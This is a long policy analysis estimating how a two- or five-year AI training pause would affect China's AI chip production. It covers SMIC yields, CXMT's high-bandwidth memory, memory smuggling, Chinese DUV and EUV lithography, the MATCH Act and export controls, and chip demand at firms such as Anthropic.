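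Five years would give SMIC time to bring N+5 into production and Huawei time to launch its first folded Ascend. If SMIC achieved both the yield and density gains, each wafer could provide about 2.6 times as much computing power as in 2026. SMIC would by then have made most of its possible yield gains, because yield cannot exceed 100%. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC, so SMIC might reach TSMC's current level in five years, but TSMC's factories would keep improving throughout the pause.

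Capacity could grow well beyond the 80,000 wafers assumed in the table if Beijing came close to its 2030 target. That depends on whether Chinese factories can get enough lithography machines from abroad or from Chinese toolmakers. Even with a longer pause, SMIC would have an EUV machine only if someone built or sold it one. Extra logic dies would still need memory to go with them.

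## Chinese high-bandwidth memory

SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Huawei can use, because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. China made very little HBM in 2025, so its output could grow several times over during a two-year pause.

### How companies make HBM

To make HBM, a memory maker starts with wafers of DRAM, the working memory found in every computer. It etches deep, narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper so that data can travel up and down the stack. It then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds its back until the wafer is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half as thick as a sheet of paper. It cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and stacks eight or twelve good ones on a base die that controls the flow of data. Tiny solder bumps join the layers. The maker tests the finished stack again before packaging.

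Thinned dies can crack or warp, and one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35% of the HBM dies made by CXMT, China's leading memory maker, are good, and that about 70% of its eight-layer stacks then survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. Taller stacks are harder to make because every added layer can fail. If each layer has the same chance of failing, a 70% assembly yield for eight layers implies 59% for twelve.

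An AI chip needs many memory dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies but needs 64 good memory dies, because it has eight stacks of HBM with eight layers each. HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity, because a wafer of HBM dies stores less than a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up what each source of memory could support. The H100e figures below are rounded.

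| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lower-bandwidth memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM.

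Most of China's foreign HBM came from Samsung. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in that month. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of these stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, if a fifth of chips failed in packaging. The other 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

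Smugglers can hide HBM inside other products. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-working chips with HBM attached. They thought this had stopped by September 2025. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices and partner companies. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules, and the buyers remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips.

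Epoch AI uses unusual jumps in the two distributors' revenue to estimate the volume of smuggling, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative.

Huawei's other solution was to design a chip, the 950PR, that does not need HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, so it suits prefill better than decoding.

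### Was memory really the bottleneck?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that a shortage of HBM, rather than of logic dies, would limit Huawei's chip production. They expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascend chips that year, but calculated that it could have made 1,175,000 with enough HBM. For 2026, they forecast about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with Chinese HBM alone, and more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

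They also noted that Chinese negotiators in trade talks asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Their forecast for Chinese HBM has held up well. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 240,000. But Huawei needed less memory for that many chips because the 950DT has four HBM stacks instead of eight.

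They were too pessimistic about Huawei's total output. They expected it to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, half of them 950PRs. Huawei got around the HBM shortage by making a less versatile chip, which is itself good evidence of the shortage.

### CXMT in late 2026

The generations of HBM, from older to newer, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. Most of the stockpiled Samsung memory is HBM2E, but the 950DT needs at least HBM3.

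Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and they thought it might skip to HBM3E. By August it was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

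Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. CXMT's yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. One of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

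A 20% to 30% yield is poor but slightly encouraging for CXMT, because Wang and colleagues had estimated 25% for HBM3 and expected HBM3E to be worse.

Foreign companies are also advancing. By July, Samsung was expanding sales of HBM4 and sending customers samples of HBM4E. CEIAS puts CXMT three to four years behind the leaders.

It is unclear who makes the HBM in Huawei's newest chips. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The latter is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM would support 240,000 chips this year. Some of the memory could be smuggled or come from a supplier that Huawei wants to keep secret. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes claims,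 which Huawei denies, that the company runs DRAM factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker.

Even if none of those 240,000 chips were made, Huawei's 2026 output would fall only from 880,000 to 760,000 H100e. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would be a bigger concern, because they assume that Chinese HBM production is already growing quickly.

Huawei is also designing HBM. It plans to present a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei and CXMT will present their memory research at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Wang and colleagues think custom HBM could let the two companies close the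 gap in bandwidth. But a conference paper would not show that CXMT can make the design at a reasonable yield.

### Expansion plans and the memory shortage

CXMT already makes a lot of ordinary DRAM. It had about 10% of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect it to expand quickly and to give more of its factory space to HBM.

| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM (wafers a month) |
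|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

The HBM forecast assumes that the government pushes CXMT to make more HBM. Commercially, CXMT would do better to make ordinary DRAM, which currently earns higher margins and provides far more memory per wafer. The prospectus for its stock market listing did not mention HBM. But state investors own more than 30% of the company, and Beijing badly wants AI chips.

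AI has caused a worldwide memory shortage and sharply raised prices. CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall. Wang and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse in 2027 and perhaps last through 2028.

Reuters reports that the Chinese AI chip designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by 20% to 50%, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

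The shortage is mostly good for CXMT, which earned $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 after years of losses and can use the money to build factories. An expert quoted in Fortune's *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026) expects Chinese memory makers to expand much faster than foreign ones because they can draw on China's capital market and government support. But high memory prices also make it more expensive for CXMT to switch production to HBM.

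### Why more memory would not be enough

Epoch AI compares what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM with what Nvidia will make. It breaks the gap down into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each gets per gigabyte. The amount of usable HBM depends on the number of wafers and the yield.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
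| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The total is the product of the other two rows. For 2028, 11% times 9% is 0.99%, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, or roughly 1 million H100e.

The gap in computing power per gigabyte widens partly because Huawei's 960DT increases memory proportionally more than speed. Nvidia, by contrast, is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory because of the shortage, down from the terabyte in early reports. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes.

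Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Suppose Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories. It would then have 11 times its domestic supply, or about as much usable HBM as Nvidia. But Nvidia would still get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

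Smuggling that much memory is also implausible. It would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and it would take about 13 times as much memory as China stockpiled in 2024.

Huawei could make more chips by putting less memory on each one. If it gave the 960DT 96 gigabytes instead of 288, the same Chinese HBM would support three times as many chips, or about 3 million H100e in 2028. SMIC would have to make three times as many logic dies, and some large models would run less efficiently. Huawei's output would still be only 3% of Nvidia's.

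Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM will supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Memory bandwidth matters for inference, the main use of chips during a pause.

### What a pause would change in memory

A three-month pause would end before it could affect Chinese HBM. A memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so the chips Huawei finished between January and March 2027 would contain memory started between about August and October 2026.

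If CXMT's capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures above, chips finished in 2028 will draw on about 60,000 HBM wafers a month, up from about 9,000 for those finished in 2026. Raising yield from 25% to 50% would also double the usable HBM from each wafer, a larger gain than SMIC could expect from better yields over the same period.

Chinese HBM is likely to improve more relative to its foreign rivals in two years than any other part of China's chip supply. The gap in transistor density, for example, should stay at about twofold. But Huawei will have used up its foreign stockpile by then, and Nvidia's output is growing quickly. To keep its output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, as in 2026, Huawei would need to produce about 3.8 million H100e in 2028. Chinese HBM would support only about 1 million of these, and the rest would have to use smuggled HBM or slower memory.

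The forecast could easily be too high or too low. If CXMT's expansion ran a year late, CXMT would have only about half as many HBM wafers for the chips finished in 2028. If Beijing made CXMT use half its capacity for HBM, Chinese HBM might support about 2.5 million H100e a year. To do this, CXMT would have to buy much more stacking equipment and give up profitable DRAM sales during a shortage. Some of that equipment may come from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing machines to assemble HBM.

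SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would keep expanding too. Wang and colleagues expect them to add capacity for a combined 620,000 or so DRAM wafers a month between 2026 and 2028, compared with 235,000 at CXMT. CXMT's capacity would still grow faster, by nearly 90% compared with about 40% for the other three.

They would also be making better memory. Huawei's plans for the Ascend 970 suggest it expects to have HBM between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. Nvidia should be using HBM4 or HBM4E by then, possibly with a custom base die. Nvidia says this die increases bandwidth by 30% over HBM4E and leaves more room on the logic die for calculations. China could therefore catch up considerably in the quantity of HBM while staying about as far behind in quality.

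Looser export controls on HBM could matter more than two years of progress at CXMT. Another 13 million stacks like those China bought in 2024 would support about 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 1 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about as much in all of 2028, and imported stacks could arrive much sooner. China has already asked for looser HBM controls, so it would probably ask again in negotiations over a pause. The main practical obstacle would be the memory shortage, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have little HBM to spare unless American companies bought less.

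Stopping HBM smuggling would have a much smaller effect. At the smuggling rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, it would reduce Huawei's output by about 40,000 H100e a year, or less than 5%.

Chinese HBM could become plentiful over five years. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT could then make ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, assumes that Chinese memory makers process a combined 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Some estimates put the total at 1.4 million, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100e with the other assumptions unchanged.

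CXMT would need many more machines to expand that much. It can probably make its next generation of DRAM without EUV lithography, as Micron did, but Wang and colleagues expect production to be harder and yields to be lower. American controls already limit its access to some advanced chipmaking equipment, so a five-year pause would help CXMT most if it could keep importing DUV machines or buy good ones from Chinese toolmakers.

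## Chinese lithography machines

China's chipmakers still buy their best lithography machines from ASML, but Chinese toolmakers are trying to build their own immersion DUV and EUV machines. The DUV machines would let SMIC make more 7 nm-class chips without foreign suppliers, and the EUV machines would let it make much denser chips.

### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second inside a vacuum chamber. The laser turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the plasma's temperature as 200,000°C. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and a curved mirror collects it. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, and a final set shrinks the mask's pattern and projects it onto the wafer.

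DUV machines focus light with lenses, but glass absorbs EUV light, so EUV machines have to use mirrors. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, which leaves less than 3% after ten mirrors.

The source therefore has to be powerful, or each exposure takes too long. But more power heats the mirrors, which can distort the pattern. Tin debris can also coat the mirrors and make them reflect less light. The machine has to move the wafer and the mask at high speed while keeping them aligned to within a few nanometres. It also has to run for long periods without stopping, because an idle machine holds up the whole factory. Progress on one of these problems is of little use until engineers have solved the others.

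American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that ASML's main advantage lies in making all the parts work together. Each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### The machines SMIC uses now

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML DUV machines to process about 70,000 wafers a month at its two advanced factories in Shanghai. Nikkei reported output of only about 20,000 for the whole country. If both figures are right, SMIC could increase production considerably before needing more lithography machines, provided it could solve its other problems.

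No Chinese company has yet replaced ASML's machines in advanced production. SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has worked on DUV machines since 2002. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold very few, and most of its customers use its machines for packaging. Yuliangsheng, a newer company partly owned by the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, has moved faster. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV machine for 28 nm chips.

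In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first ones in 2026. The Information's sources would not name the manufacturer, but Yuliangsheng and SMEE both fit the description.

"Mass production" overstates China's output of lithography machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts it at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The Chinese machines may also contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If Yuliangsheng has no Chinese substitute, it can build only as many machines as it can get Zeiss lenses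 for.

Even five machines a year could matter if they worked well. If a machine completes 100,000 exposures a month and an advanced wafer needs 50, five machines could handle 10,000 wafers a month, half of what Nikkei reported for all of China. The first Chinese machines are unlikely to be as fast or accurate as this assumes, but they could take over 28 nm production and free ASML machines for 7 nm.

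ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the July news. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion DUV machines would reach large-scale commercial production at 7 nm in the mid-2030s. A few 28 nm machines do not disprove that forecast, and the AI Futures Project had already expected Yuliangsheng to have something like ASML's 2009 machine by 2027. If China reached that stage in 2026 instead and then advanced at ASML's pace, it would reach large-scale 7 nm production between 2032 and 2035, about a year earlier than the same method gave before.

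### China's EUV prototype and light source

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a complete EUV prototype. It fills most of a factory floor and has produced EUV light since early 2025, but it has not made working chips. The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. They used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The optics have been their biggest difficulty because they cannot get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

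American Affairs calls it highly likely that the team has produced EUV light, but says industry observers have seen no independent proof. It also notes that the team had no spare EUV machine to take apart, so the salvaged parts probably came from DUV machines. Engineers can reuse a DUV machine's systems for handling and positioning wafers in an EUV machine, but not its lenses.

The most optimistic account in American Affairs is that the prototype has existed for almost two years and that SiCarrier is already building a production process around it. Nobody has confirmed this. James reported in August 2026 that the prototype had still made no chips, and CEIAS thinks China's EUV prototypes are most likely far from reliable or fully functional.

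In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, showed a separate EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and 90% of its components are Chinese. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. With the same optics and light-sensitive film, an exposure that took 20 seconds at 250 watts would take more than five minutes at 15 watts.

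Langdao Silex expects to mass-produce its EUV light source in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Even if the company met its schedule, someone would still have to build the rest of the lithography machine.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who suspects a political motive for publicising such prototypes, as China may want to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Ahn also notes that a Korean company, Esol, could truthfully claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

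### How long each step took ASML

ASML needed almost two decades to get from a working prototype to commercial chips.

| Year | Stage of EUV development |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial development |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006 to 2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML completes its first full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
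| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV for commercial 7 nm chips |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for commercial 5 nm chips |

ASML took seven years to turn the 2010 prototype into a production machine. TSMC then needed another three to make 5 nm chips with that machine, even though it was the world's best foundry and had worked closely with ASML throughout.

This is partly because a factory needs much more than the machine. It needs a film that reacts to EUV light, masks with almost no defects, and tools to inspect them. It also needs electron-beam machines to write the masks, and American Affairs finds no Chinese supplier with a proven machine of the necessary quality. Chinese companies have barely begun work on EUV films and supply less than 1% even of DUV films.

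The AI Futures Project places the Shenzhen prototype at about the level of ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* (Tom's Hardware) cites an analyst who puts China slightly further behind. At ASML's pace, China would still have at least 12 years to go after completing the prototype in 2025.

### Why China might be faster or slower

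Chinese engineers know which approach works. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, so they can skip that experiment. They can also read decades of published research, take apart imported DUV machines and hire people who have built EUV machines. Reuters found recruitment programmes that offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Members of the Shenzhen project said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

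Spying may also help China develop lithography machines. The AI Futures Project reports that China has hacked ASML several times. Existing AI models could speed up development by writing control software and simulating designs, and a training-only pause would not stop engineers from using them.

China is less constrained by money than ASML was, whose suppliers had to invest without knowing whether EUV would be profitable. The third phase of China's main semiconductor fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its stated priorities. China is also developing several light sources at once, including one at Tsinghua that uses a particle accelerator. Any of them might prove easier to scale up than ASML's.

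China's weaker suppliers could cancel out much of this advantage. Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders when they began working on EUV, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects and have little experience of commercial production. Engineers can copy a design without learning how to make mirrors accurately enough or to a consistent standard.

Chinese foundries have also been reluctant to work with Chinese toolmakers. Toolmakers improve their machines by watching them process real wafers, but a foundry that can use an ASML machine loses output and yield by switching to a Chinese one. Huawei may be able to overcome this reluctance. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes the company backing lithography suppliers and connecting them with SMIC. Engineers could also test Chinese machines at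 the factories linked to Huawei without disrupting SMIC's production.

### When China might have working EUV

Published forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044, largely because they describe different achievements.

| Source | What China would have | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government target, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, quoted by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
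| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, cited by the AI Futures Project | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Domestic advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |

The AI Futures Project estimated its dates in two ways. The first method matches China's prototype to a stage in ASML's history and adds the time ASML took from there, which gives 2037 to 2039. The second uses the 23 years between the 1997 consortium and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's effort, gives 2038 to 2044.

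Both methods rely on a single example, ASML, because no other company has succeeded. The AI Futures Project calls its dates a baseline to adjust, not a final forecast. The first method seems more useful because it starts from a machine that reportedly exists, while the second depends on deciding when a national effort began.

Even if a prototype produces chips in 2030, large-scale production could still be several years away. If China had the equivalent of ASML's 2010 machine in 2030 and then worked twice as fast as ASML and TSMC did, it would begin commercial 5 nm production in 2035. According to American Affairs, a working machine could arrive before 2030 if China has made more progress in secret than the press has reported. That is possible, but the machine would still need years of work inside a factory.

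A recent article by Chinese academics and industry executives proposed more modest goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They wanted China to secure its own supply chain for 28 nm chips, stabilize 14 nm production and begin trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line. All of these are possible with DUV. If people inside the industry expected large-scale EUV production by 2030, they would probably have aimed higher.

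The AI Futures Project advises paying more attention to what Chinese factories install than to announcements. SMIC using many Yuliangsheng machines for production would be stronger evidence of progress than another prototype.

### Controls on machines, parts and servicing

The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. It also restricts many of ASML's better DUV machines and limits which Chinese factories may buy the rest. Some factories can still import the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. SMIC's advanced factories cannot, but restricted users may get the machines anyway. American Affairs reports that Huawei's factories have some ASML machines from 2023 and 2024, probably bought in part through intermediaries.

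The MATCH Act would close most of this route and end ASML's servicing in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic harm, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Congress may soon pass the MATCH Act regardless. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three such bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval that congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill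 every year for more than half a century, but the effect on servicing will depend on the final text.

SMIC could keep production going for a while after ASML's engineers left by using up its spare parts, buying more second-hand and taking others from machines on its older lines. But lasers wear out, lenses degrade and alignment drifts. Drift is especially harmful in multipatterning.

If a tenth of SMIC's machines failed each year and it could neither repair nor replace them, its capacity of 70,000 wafers a month would fall to about 68,000 after three months, 57,000 after two years and 41,000 after five. If a fifth failed each year, capacity would fall to about 45,000 after two years and 23,000 after five. These failure rates are illustrative, and good Chinese repair teams could keep losses much lower.

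The memory maker YMTC lost access to American equipment and servicing in 2022 and has kept operating. SMIC would have a harder time, because Chinese companies make good substitutes for many etching and deposition machines but not for advanced lithography machines. On the earlier assumptions, SMIC would need about 35 lithography machines to produce its 70,000 wafers. If it lost a tenth of them each year, it would need three or four replacements a year. Chinese toolmakers could meet that need only if their machines were good enough for 7 nm production or could replace ASML machines on older lines, freeing those for 7 nm.

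ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so because it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. But the argument is plausible, because a foundry that cannot buy or repair ASML machines has to use Chinese ones, and its engineers then help to improve them. The act would probably reduce Chinese chip output for several years and could increase it later.

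### Why the date of a pause matters

A three-month pause would change nothing in lithography. At the current rate, Chinese toolmakers would deliver one or two DUV machines.

Chinese manufacturers might deliver about ten lithography machines during a two-year pause beginning in January 2027. These could add useful capacity, especially if SMIC lost access to ASML's machines or engineers. Chinese EUV machines would not contribute, because even if the Shenzhen team met the government's 2028 target, it would have only a prototype that could make some working chips.

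A five-year pause from the same date would end in January 2032. By then SMIC might be running test wafers on a Chinese EUV machine, but it would probably still make nearly all its AI chips with DUV. China is more likely to build more and better DUV machines, which could help SMIC produce more chips, though not much denser ones.

The same five-year pause would have a very different effect if it began later. Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, which includes all of the AI Futures Project's 2037 to 2039 range for Chinese EUV production. SMIC could begin that pause limited to DUV and end it making chips at 5 nm or below. It would still be behind TSMC, which would have two decades of practice with EUV, and it would need many machines to match TSMC's volume. But by the time training resumed, China would no longer face the limit on chip density that protects the American lead today.

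## Demand for chips during a training halt

During a training-only pause, chip factories would expand only if customers kept ordering more chips. American buyers might order fewer if they could no longer train larger models. Chinese buyers might too, although many have other reasons to buy.

### How AI companies use their chips

A large training run uses a tiny share of the world's AI chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 8,000 H100s for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Eight thousand H100s are about 0.04% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip designers had sold worldwide by the start of 2026.

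Some runs are larger. In an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another commenter pointed out that it covers only "most" models and that the most powerful ones may have used more. Even ten runs of 10^27 operations in one year would need only about 800,000 H100s, or 4% of the 20 million.

Research takes far more chips than the final training runs. In their research, companies test ideas on small models, generate training data and run AI agents that write code. Epoch AI has compared three developers' spending on computing power for research and development, including training, with their spending on inference for customers. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese.

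| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic has since published its accounts. Downing (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

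IFP cites a forecast that inference will take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. The forecast can be right even if Anthropic uses most of its compute for R&D, because many companies run models without developing their own, and R&D involves a lot of inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that research done by AI systems took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July.

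How many chips a pause would free depends on what it bans. A limit on the size of training runs would leave most experiments running, while the MIRI treaty would also ban much of the research into better training methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a broader limit with a hypothetical company that starts with 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. After cutting capabilities work to about 20%, the company can use 51% for customers.

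That company could serve 2.7 times as much demand without buying more chips, so its orders might fall at first. But the spare capacity might not last long. If use of the company's models grew by 45% a quarter, customers would fill the extra capacity in about eight months. Anthropic's revenue grew that fast in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A pause that stopped only the largest runs would free fewer chips, so customers would fill them sooner.

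### If customers keep American orders growing

American demand matters more to the hardware gap than anything Chinese factories could do in two years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. With steady growth, Nvidia would produce about 148 million H100e over 2027 and 2028, compared with 46 million if its output stayed at the 2026 level. The difference is more than 100 times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

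Most of that difference would be in the American stock of AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

So far, customers want more inference than companies can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents still grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better at inference than their arithmetic speed implies, which gives companies a reason to keep buying them even if they train nothing.

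Demand for older chips also points to a shortage. IFP reports that the typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although prices usually fall as chips age. Google said demand was so high that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use.

In October 2025 Nvidia reported a backlog of $500 billion for 2025 and 2026, and in March 2026 Huang predicted sales of at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. Demand for TSMC's 3 nm wafers was three times what it could make, and all three big HBM makers had sold their entire 2026 production. TSMC could therefore lose many orders before any of its machines stood idle. It could probably lose fewer than these figures suggest, because customers tend to order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

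Long contracts would also support orders for a while. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, with some contracts lasting up to 20 years. Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion, which is roughly the figure when Anthropic's deals with SpaceX and its planned data-centre leases are added. A three-month pause would barely affect these commitments, but a longer one might lead Anthropic to renegotiate them.

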